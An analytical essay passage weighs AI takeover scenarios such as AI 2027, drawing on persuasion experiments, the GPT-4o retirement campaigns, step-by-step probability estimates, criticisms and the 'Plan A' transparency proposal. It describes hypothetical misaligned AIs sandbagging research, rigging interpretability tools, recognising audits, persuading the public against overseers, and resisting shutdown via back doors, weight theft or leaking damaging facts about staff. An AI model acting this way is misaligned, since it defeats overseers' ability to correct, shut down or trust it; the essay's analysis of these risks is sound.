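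Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor tailored AI messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may be compatible, because the advantage in the British experiments was only about three points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, while giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points. They estimated that a system combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. About 30% of that system's claims would be inaccurate.

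The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it didn't become more persuasive. This counts somewhat against Veld, who gives the misaligned AIs a significant advantage in information warfare because law, honesty and human approval don't constrain them. In a conversation, an honest AI with plenty of true claims might do about as well. A dishonest AI would still have the advantage of being able to pretend to be thousands of people.

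Firm opinions are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot raised support for its candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. Few people have a settled opinion on whether a technical test of Agent-4 was sound, so Veld's AIs may have picked a subject on which opinions are relatively easy to change.

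AI is now also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes.

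Speed and length explain most of the gap in persuasiveness between the models and the human debaters. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the persuader had lied to them.

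These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Models had also been better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers could detect no effect from either. A campaign that takes years, like the Omegas', would have to keep persuading people. Fading matters less to Agent-4 and Deep-2, which need their claims to be believed for only a few weeks.

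### Chatbots in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics, and researchers paid them for it. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside a study can ignore a chatbot, and that many other messages compete for their attention.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it. After four weeks for users to get used to it, one group's assistant spent eight weeks under secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular payments to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally. Another group used a normal assistant and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

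| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words on basic income | 54 per conversation that raised it | 212 |

The researchers chose basic income partly because it comes up easily in conversations about work and money, but after five weeks the stealth assistant had mentioned it to only a third of its users. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of users never heard its case. During one week in September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

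Even among people whom the assistant did reach, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so rare openings don't fully explain the small overall effect. A brief remark in a conversation about something else is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument. On these figures, an AI that got 5% of its users to have one openly persuasive conversation would change overall support by about one point (21 × 0.05), as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion aimed at everyone. This assumes that the 5% would be as easy to persuade as paid participants, but people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may well have firmer opinions.

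A one-point effect could still decide a close vote. If 40% of voters used such an assistant, support would change by 0.4 points and the gap between yes and no by 0.8 points. But the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on a vote could be zero.

Users rated the stealth assistant as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade than the normal one, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In a cruder and far more obvious case, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025, during conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, so a person was apparently responsible.

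It is unclear how much of this applies to a misaligned AI. Velez and colleagues gave their assistant a deliberately restrained instruction and didn't train it to persuade. A much more capable model might find better opportunities to persuade, choose the users who are easiest to influence, or argue only just before a decision. The researchers suggest that outsiders could catch a biased chatbot by regularly sending it the same questions and comparing the answers. That should work against a company that quietly changes its chatbot's instructions, but a model that could recognize the audit might answer those questions without bias.

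The experiment still suggests that chatbots are the weaker half of the AIs' campaign in Veld's scenario. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would do better if the subject were already in the news, as Agent-4's shutdown would be, because users would then raise it themselves.

### Being useful and liked

An AI that relies on popularity isn't arguing for anything, so it doesn't need an opening in the conversation. Velez and colleagues found weak evidence of how this could start. In the first four weeks, while users were getting used to the assistant, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, more than their trust in AI generally. However, the researchers paid the participants and had no comparison group of people who didn't use the assistant. The later drop in users' willingness to recommend the stealth assistant suggests that popularity and hidden persuasion interfere with each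 other. An AI that depends on being liked therefore has a reason to argue as little as possible, which fits Agent-5's behavior.

The best real example is the campaign to save GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users found unusually warm. When OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model permanently and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users campaigned again, some describing the model as a friend or partner, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13.

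Users directed both campaigns, and there is no sign that GPT-4o organized anything. Training had made the model pleasant, people became attached to it, and in August their attachment changed the company's decision about whether to keep it running. Agent-5's popularity is supposed to have the same effect in *AI 2027*, but GPT-4o's influence was unintentional.

The second campaign suggests that such campaigns have limits, since a small group of devoted users couldn't save a model that the company no longer wanted to offer. The result might have been different if the group had included much of the cabinet and Congress, as Agent-5's users do. OpenAI was also choosing between products, not shutting down a model that its safety team suspected of scheming. Users might be less loyal to such a model.

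Public distrust of AI is a larger obstacle. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's net approval is −35% in July and falling toward −40% in August. Raising it from −35% even to zero would require 17.5% of Americans to move from disapproval to approval. The stealth experiment provides no evidence that quiet persuasion could do this.

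Kokotajlo and colleagues instead attribute the change in public opinion to prosperity and good products. This cause is more plausible, but the timing is hard to believe. In October the country is in uproar over Agent-4, and by the end of December people are full of optimism, even though most of them can use only apps and smaller AIs that Agent-5 has designed, and many have reason to fear for their jobs. A change in mood over a year or two would be much easier to accept.

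Distrust of AI may also protect people less than it seems to, since someone can dislike AI companies and still accept a chatbot's argument about taxes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling a message as AI-generated hasn't been found to make it less persuasive.

### From opinion to decision

Even a large change in public opinion affects an AI's overseers only if people act on it and the overseers give way. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, on whether people act. A short conversation with an AI made people more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

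Across models and strategies, the researchers found no correlation between the conversations' effect on people's opinions and their effect on signing. Giving people information was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't yet support the cause, and mostly got signatures from people who already did.

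An AI that wants public pressure on its overseers might therefore do better to mobilize its admirers than to convert its critics. The GPT-4o campaigns show that a popular model can have admirers who are ready to act. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether an AI could get people to do something more demanding, such as joining a protest.

Whether overseers give way to public pressure depends a great deal on what they already want. In *AI 2027*, public opinion has little effect unless the people in charge are divided. The White House knows in August that AI is deeply unpopular, but it offers job training and unemployment insurance and continues the race. In the slowdown ending, the October outcry helps tip a divided committee toward caution. In the race ending, the President continues despite a public that mostly favors talks with China.

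Agent-5's popularity matters less to the plot than it appears to, because it comes after the decisions that put Agent-5 in power. By the time OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, the committee has voted, the President has turned down a treaty and officials already depend on the AI. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, humans probably had their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027. Public affection for Agent-5 could still make a late attempt to shut it down more difficult.

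Veld leaves a larger gap, because no scene shows a leader changing course under public pressure. More countries call on the United States to stop its AI development while the bots are active, but Agent-4 has also written to their leaders directly. Some of the governments that use Agent-4, such as Russia's and Iran's, can ignore public opinion more easily than most, and neither India nor Brazil is due to hold a national election in late 2027. The bots may only give leaders a justification for something they already want to do.

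## How likely the steps are when taken together

A scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is plausible, because all of the steps have to happen. In *AI 2027*, a model has to acquire goals of its own, hide them from the people looking for them, stay in use after a warning, shape its successor, and gain so much authority that nobody can stop it.

Readers easily overlook this because detail makes a story feel more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group typically gave estimates more than three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one alone.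 The invasion gave them a reason for the break, so they could picture it.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that writers, too, may overestimate the likelihood of a scenario they work out in great detail, because people rate events they can easily imagine as more likely. According to Brookings (2020), planners who rely on a single scenario are also more prone to anchoring, in which their first estimate of a risk becomes the basis for all later ones.

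The opposite mistake is to dismiss an outcome because one story that leads to it is improbable. A particular house is very unlikely to burn down next Tuesday because of a faulty toaster, but fire insurance is still worth buying because fires can start in many other ways. If 30 stories in which a misaligned AI takes control each had a 1% probability, and no two could both come true, their combined probability would be 30%. But if every story requires an AI with a hidden long-term goal, and the probability of such an AI is 10%, their combined probability can't exceed 10%, however many stories there are.

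Researchers who estimate the probability of an AI disaster usually estimate the outcome, not the steps leading to it. wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of misaligned AI disrupting ordinary life within a year at maybe 20%, counting collateral damage such as major wars. Both figures are personal judgments, and neither is an estimate of how likely the plot of *AI 2027* is.

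### Five steps at 70%

Suppose, using invented figures, that a takeover by influence needs five steps, each with a 70% probability. If the steps are independent, the probability of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Now suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In trusting worlds, AI is very capable and its overseers trust it, so each step has a 95% probability. In resistant worlds, each step has a 45% probability. Across the two kinds of world, each step still has an average probability of 70%, but the whole chain has a probability of about 77% in trusting worlds (0.95⁵) and 2% in resistant ones (0.45⁵). The average of these is about 40%, more than twice the figure for independent steps.

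The shared cause also makes the early steps more informative:

| Steps that have already happened | Chance that the rest follow, if independent | Chance that the rest follow, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 40% |
| 1 | 24% | 57% |
| 2 | 34% | 72% |
| 3 | 49% | 84% |
| 4 | 70% | 93% |

If the first two steps succeed, people in this example should be 82% confident that they live in a trusting world. If the first step fails, their confidence should drop from 50% to about 8%. Real failures rarely provide such strong evidence. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach, for example, is only weak evidence that its overseers don't simply trust their models.

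### Which steps share a cause

In *AI 2027*, several steps depend on the AI understanding AI research better than the people who check its work. This is why Agent-4 can sandbag without leaving proof, why Agent-5 can build a rigged interpretability tool, and why nobody can design a good monitor without the AIs' help. If human researchers could follow the work, all three steps would become much less likely at once.

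Another group of steps results from the race with China. The race raises the standard of proof for shutting Agent-4 down, makes the company reluctant to use slower monitors, and gives the military a reason to adopt Agent-5 quickly. The fast pace makes both groups of steps more likely, since a slower one would let overseers repeat tests instead of trusting the results.

Some dependences between the steps work against the AI. The abilities that make a model useful can also frighten its overseers, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. If overseers trusted AI most where it was least capable, multiplying the steps' average probabilities would overstate the chance that they all happen. For example, if two steps each average 70%, but one is at 95% wherever the other is at 45%, the probability of both is about 43%, compared with 49% if they were independent.

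The probability of the hidden goal should be estimated separately, because overseers' trust in a model doesn't make it more likely to have one. If the model has a 20% chance of acquiring such a goal, and the five invented steps all come after that, the total falls from 40% to about 8%. Experiments have found models that learn to please their graders, but they haven't established that any model has kept a secret aim for months, so the hidden goal is probably the weakest part of the story.

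Critics can also count too many steps. In *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't need superhuman persuasion, and most of its public popularity comes after the important decisions, so multiplying in a probability for either makes the result too low. The result is also too low if a critic assumes a single attempt at a step where the AI can fail and try again, as Veld's Agent-4 does when some governments turn it down and others accept.

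### Why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its memory

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends asking whether the world in a scenario is "in equilibrium", meaning that each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. One reader of the post objected that governments often act on ego or whim. That can reasonably explain why a human character misses an opportunity, but it is a poor explanation for an AI that the story describes as strategic.

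Agent-4 seems to fail this test in the slowdown ending. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, a reader pointed out that Agent-4 knows the methods for detecting its misalignment and works on the company's cyberdefense, so it could probably see that it had been caught. Yet Agent-4 does nothing when OpenBrain locks its shared memory. Locking the memory would also take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the AI in charge of security.

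One author called this the best objection they had received so far, and gave several replies. Agent-4's abilities might be "spikey", making it excellent at AI research but not so good at corporate politics. The committee might make its decision out of Agent-4's sight and act before Agent-4 could react. Escaping would have been extremely risky. If Agent-4 could have used politics to get its way, the story would have gone as it does in the race ending.

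The reader suggested three safer options for Agent-4. It could have planted a back door to use later, deniably let a competitor steal its weights, or leaked damaging facts about committee members and employees who favored caution. The author found these plausible, though not clearly low-risk, and said none had come up in the team's wargames. Veld's 2026 scenario later included a theft of the weights, which suggests that the wargames had missed a serious possibility.

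The reply about uneven abilities also weakens the race ending, but only a little. Agent-4 doesn't need political skill in October, since the committee votes to continue for its own reasons, but Agent-5 needs a lot of it by December, when it is advising most of the government. The AI therefore has to go from poor at office politics to excellent in about two months. A new and much stronger model that reads all of the company's messages could do this, but that is an extra assumption. According to the leaked memo, Agent-4 already has extreme persuasion abilities, which also fits poorly with the reply. A model could be good at persuading one person in a test and bad at predicting a committee, but the story doesn't describe Agent-4 that way.

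The objection counts more against the slowdown ending. If Agent-4 would have fought back, a narrow vote for caution might not have saved anyone, and some of that ending's probability should move to the race ending or to a story like Veld's. Accepting the best-known inconsistency in *AI 2027* can therefore make a reader more worried about AI takeover.

### The main criticisms

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most developed alternative view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. They argue that people will let an AI make consequential decisions only after it has been shown to be reliable in less critical ones. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

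The argument about slow adoption is strong against the robot economy and the rapid integration of AI into the military. It is weaker against the early steps, which only require the company that built the model to adopt it. Trials in less critical work protect well against an unreliable AI, but Agent-5 would pass them easily because nearly all of its advice is excellent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Models have since beaten champion debaters at changing people's opinions on policy, but getting people to act against their own interests is harder, so the prediction may still hold.

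In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a statement of common ground with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches strong general intelligence, and that it would not be normal if it got there soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AIs must not control critical systems or make important decisions, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagree mainly about whether such capable AI is coming soon. In terms of the invented example, they disagree much more about how likely the trusting world is than about what would happen in it.

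Other critics emphasize physical limits. The programmer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot (2026), writes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* that "You cannot take over the world with tokens" (the pieces of text that a language model produces). His company makes hardware, and he describes suppliers who ship the wrong part and devices that fail after 20 minutes. A chip takes three months to make however clever its designer is. An article in Nautilus made a similar argument earlier against another forecast of rapid progress, noting that CERN spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider.

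This is a good objection to the last part of *AI 2027*, in which robots multiply within a couple of years. It has little direct effect on the influence steps, because research reports, briefings and advice are all text. It affects them indirectly because Agent-5 waits to act until there are enough robots to replace people. If that took ten years instead of two, Agent-5 would have to deceive its overseers for five times as long, but officials would also have longer to become dependent on it.

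According to wennerberg, the technology critic Paris Marx dismisses AI apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and distracts from more ordinary harms. wennerberg presumes that the researchers are sincere, but sincere or not, their motives don't show whether overseers would catch a sandbagging model.

A better test is how *AI 2027*'s predictions have turned out. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, which is a reason for caution, though they reported that they had been too aggressive. Their latest figure puts progress at 75% of the predicted pace. At that pace from publication onward, the September 2027 scenes with Agent-4 would happen around the middle of 2028.

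These grades provide little evidence about the influence channels, which come later in the story. A forecaster can be roughly right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about what misaligned models or frightened committees will do. The grades mainly support the assumption that AI will be capable, which makes the trusting world in the example more likely. They don't support the assumption that overseers will trust the AI.

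### What other scenario authors assume

If authors who worked separately had arrived at the same channels, that would be some evidence that the channels are not just one team's idea. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) and the five futures by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, from the think tank CFG (the Centre for Future Generations), each contain one scenario called "Take-off" that resembles *AI 2027*:

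| Part of the story | Government Office for Science | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The AI covertly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy | Agents exaggerate results because researchers like to hear good news |
| Evidence | Fixes seem to work, and incidents look isolated | Lie detectors use older models, possibly deceptive themselves, as their baseline |
| Advice | People almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand | The AI advises the CEO and persuades him to release it |
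| Public | Mass protests against AI continue | People are enthralled at first, then protest after a near-disaster |
| Why nobody stops | An arms race with China | A race with China, and executives who dismiss the warnings |

Both narratives include the research, evidence and advice channels, but neither relies on the AI winning over the public, which fits the view that public opinion is the least necessary channel. In the British version, a leaked memo also suggests that the AI tried to copy its weights to an outside server, and people talk to AI for hours a day.

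These scenarios aren't independent evidence, however. The Centre for Future Generations got informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. The British scenario resembles *AI 2027* closely enough that it may well have been written with *AI 2027* in mind. People who write about AI risk also tend to have read the same earlier stories.

The other scenarios in each set show how the same elements could lead to different outcomes. In the British "Transformation Economy", AI systems are generally safe, but people override them less and less, so human influence erodes without any misaligned AI. In CFG's "Diplomacy", an audit finds that a military AI keeps recommending strategies that favor the company that made it. Later, a popular AI agent copies itself to rented servers, steals about $140,000 and gets caught, and governments then take safety much more seriously. Slanted advice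 and hidden sabotage both occur in this story, but the agent's early blunder exposes the danger while people can still respond.

Even CFG's "Take-off" splits into two endings after the AIs are already running whole organizations. In one, they mostly continue to serve human welfare, while in the other, drones assassinate dozens of leaders in 2032 and the AIs extort others by threatening their families. Özcan and colleagues evidently didn't think the AIs could take over through good advice alone.

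The Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely any of its scenarios is, and the fact that this kind of story is one of five in each set does not mean it has a one in five chance. For its original set in 2023, the office combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible scenarios, cut these to 13 by removing incoherent ones, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. That method deliberately includes unusual futures.

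### Scenario scrutiny and Plan A

The AI Futures Project also uses scenarios to test policies. Under "scenario scrutiny", anyone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and looks for the point where the story stops working. For example, it is hard to see how a law that made AI companies liable for harm would change the decision about Agent-4 when DeepCent is two months behind. The AI Futures Project compares the exercise to asking a builder for a blueprint, which should be necessary for winning the contract but not sufficient.

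The AI Futures Project applied this to its own proposal in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. According to the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), the deal delays superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. They call this "Plan A" and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. While writing the scenario, they noticed that the deal would need technology to verify compliance that mostly didn't exist yet, so they went back and added a crash program to develop it.

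Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the plan's leading principles are buying time and "total research transparency". Under the plan, nearly all AI research becomes public, including code, experiments and the written reasoning of the AIs that do the research. Anyone can pay for computing time in the research datacenters and run experiments on the newest models. The models' weights stay secret, even from the companies' own researchers.

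This would disrupt the influence chain in several places. OpenBrain has perhaps ten alignment researchers who could notice that Agent-4 is holding back. Under Plan A, thousands of outsiders could repeat an experiment that Agent-4 had reported as hopeless. Critics could examine a safety case before a committee accepted it, and the committee wouldn't depend on the company's own experts. With dozens of companies near the frontier, leaders could get a second opinion from a different model. Companies would have less reason to adopt unreadable "neuralese" reasoning, because their rivals would immediately share any advantage it brought.

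Plan A's greatest strength is that it acts on a common cause of the steps. If a deal like this cut the share of trusting worlds in the invented example from 50% to 20%, the probability of the whole chain would fall from 40% to 17%, even if no one fixed any particular step.

*AI 2040* also has a supplement on "AI for epistemics", meaning AI tools that help people work out what is true. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, by the research group Forethought, recommends openness about how AI-based investigations work and minimal censorship of their results. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, developers could already build several very useful tools but mostly haven't. Such a tool would help an Oversight Committee only if it didn't run on the model under suspicion; otherwise it would have the same problem as Agent-5's interpretability tool.

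### Objections to Plan A

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, likes the idea but calls it "a very tall order" in Planned Obsolescence. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up their most valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. METR ran into the limits of such a system when it assessed risks at several AI companies. It had to justify each question in advance, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. New considerations came up as soon as more people could talk about the findings.

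Plan A also starts with the kind of treaty that the President rejects in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The plan would make the later steps much less likely, but somebody first has to persuade two governments to stop racing, and open research can't help persuade them until they have agreed to it.

Publishing research could also make AI more dangerous. In an AI Futures Project discussion of the plan, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controls on large datacenters would then achieve little. The critic wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as the United States has long done with military radar. One author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. Another participant said that if only the American and Chinese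 governments had the method, each could secretly use it and break the deal.

Other readers objected that people could use published methods to improve models whose weights are already public, and that governments could never take the research back if they changed their minds. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) accepts part of this. It very roughly estimates that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects under total transparency, compared with 14% if governments kept researchers and their work inside secure datacenters. It still prefers transparency because it treats bad regulation as a greater worry than secret projects. It admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and asks people with rival plans to write them up as scenarios too.
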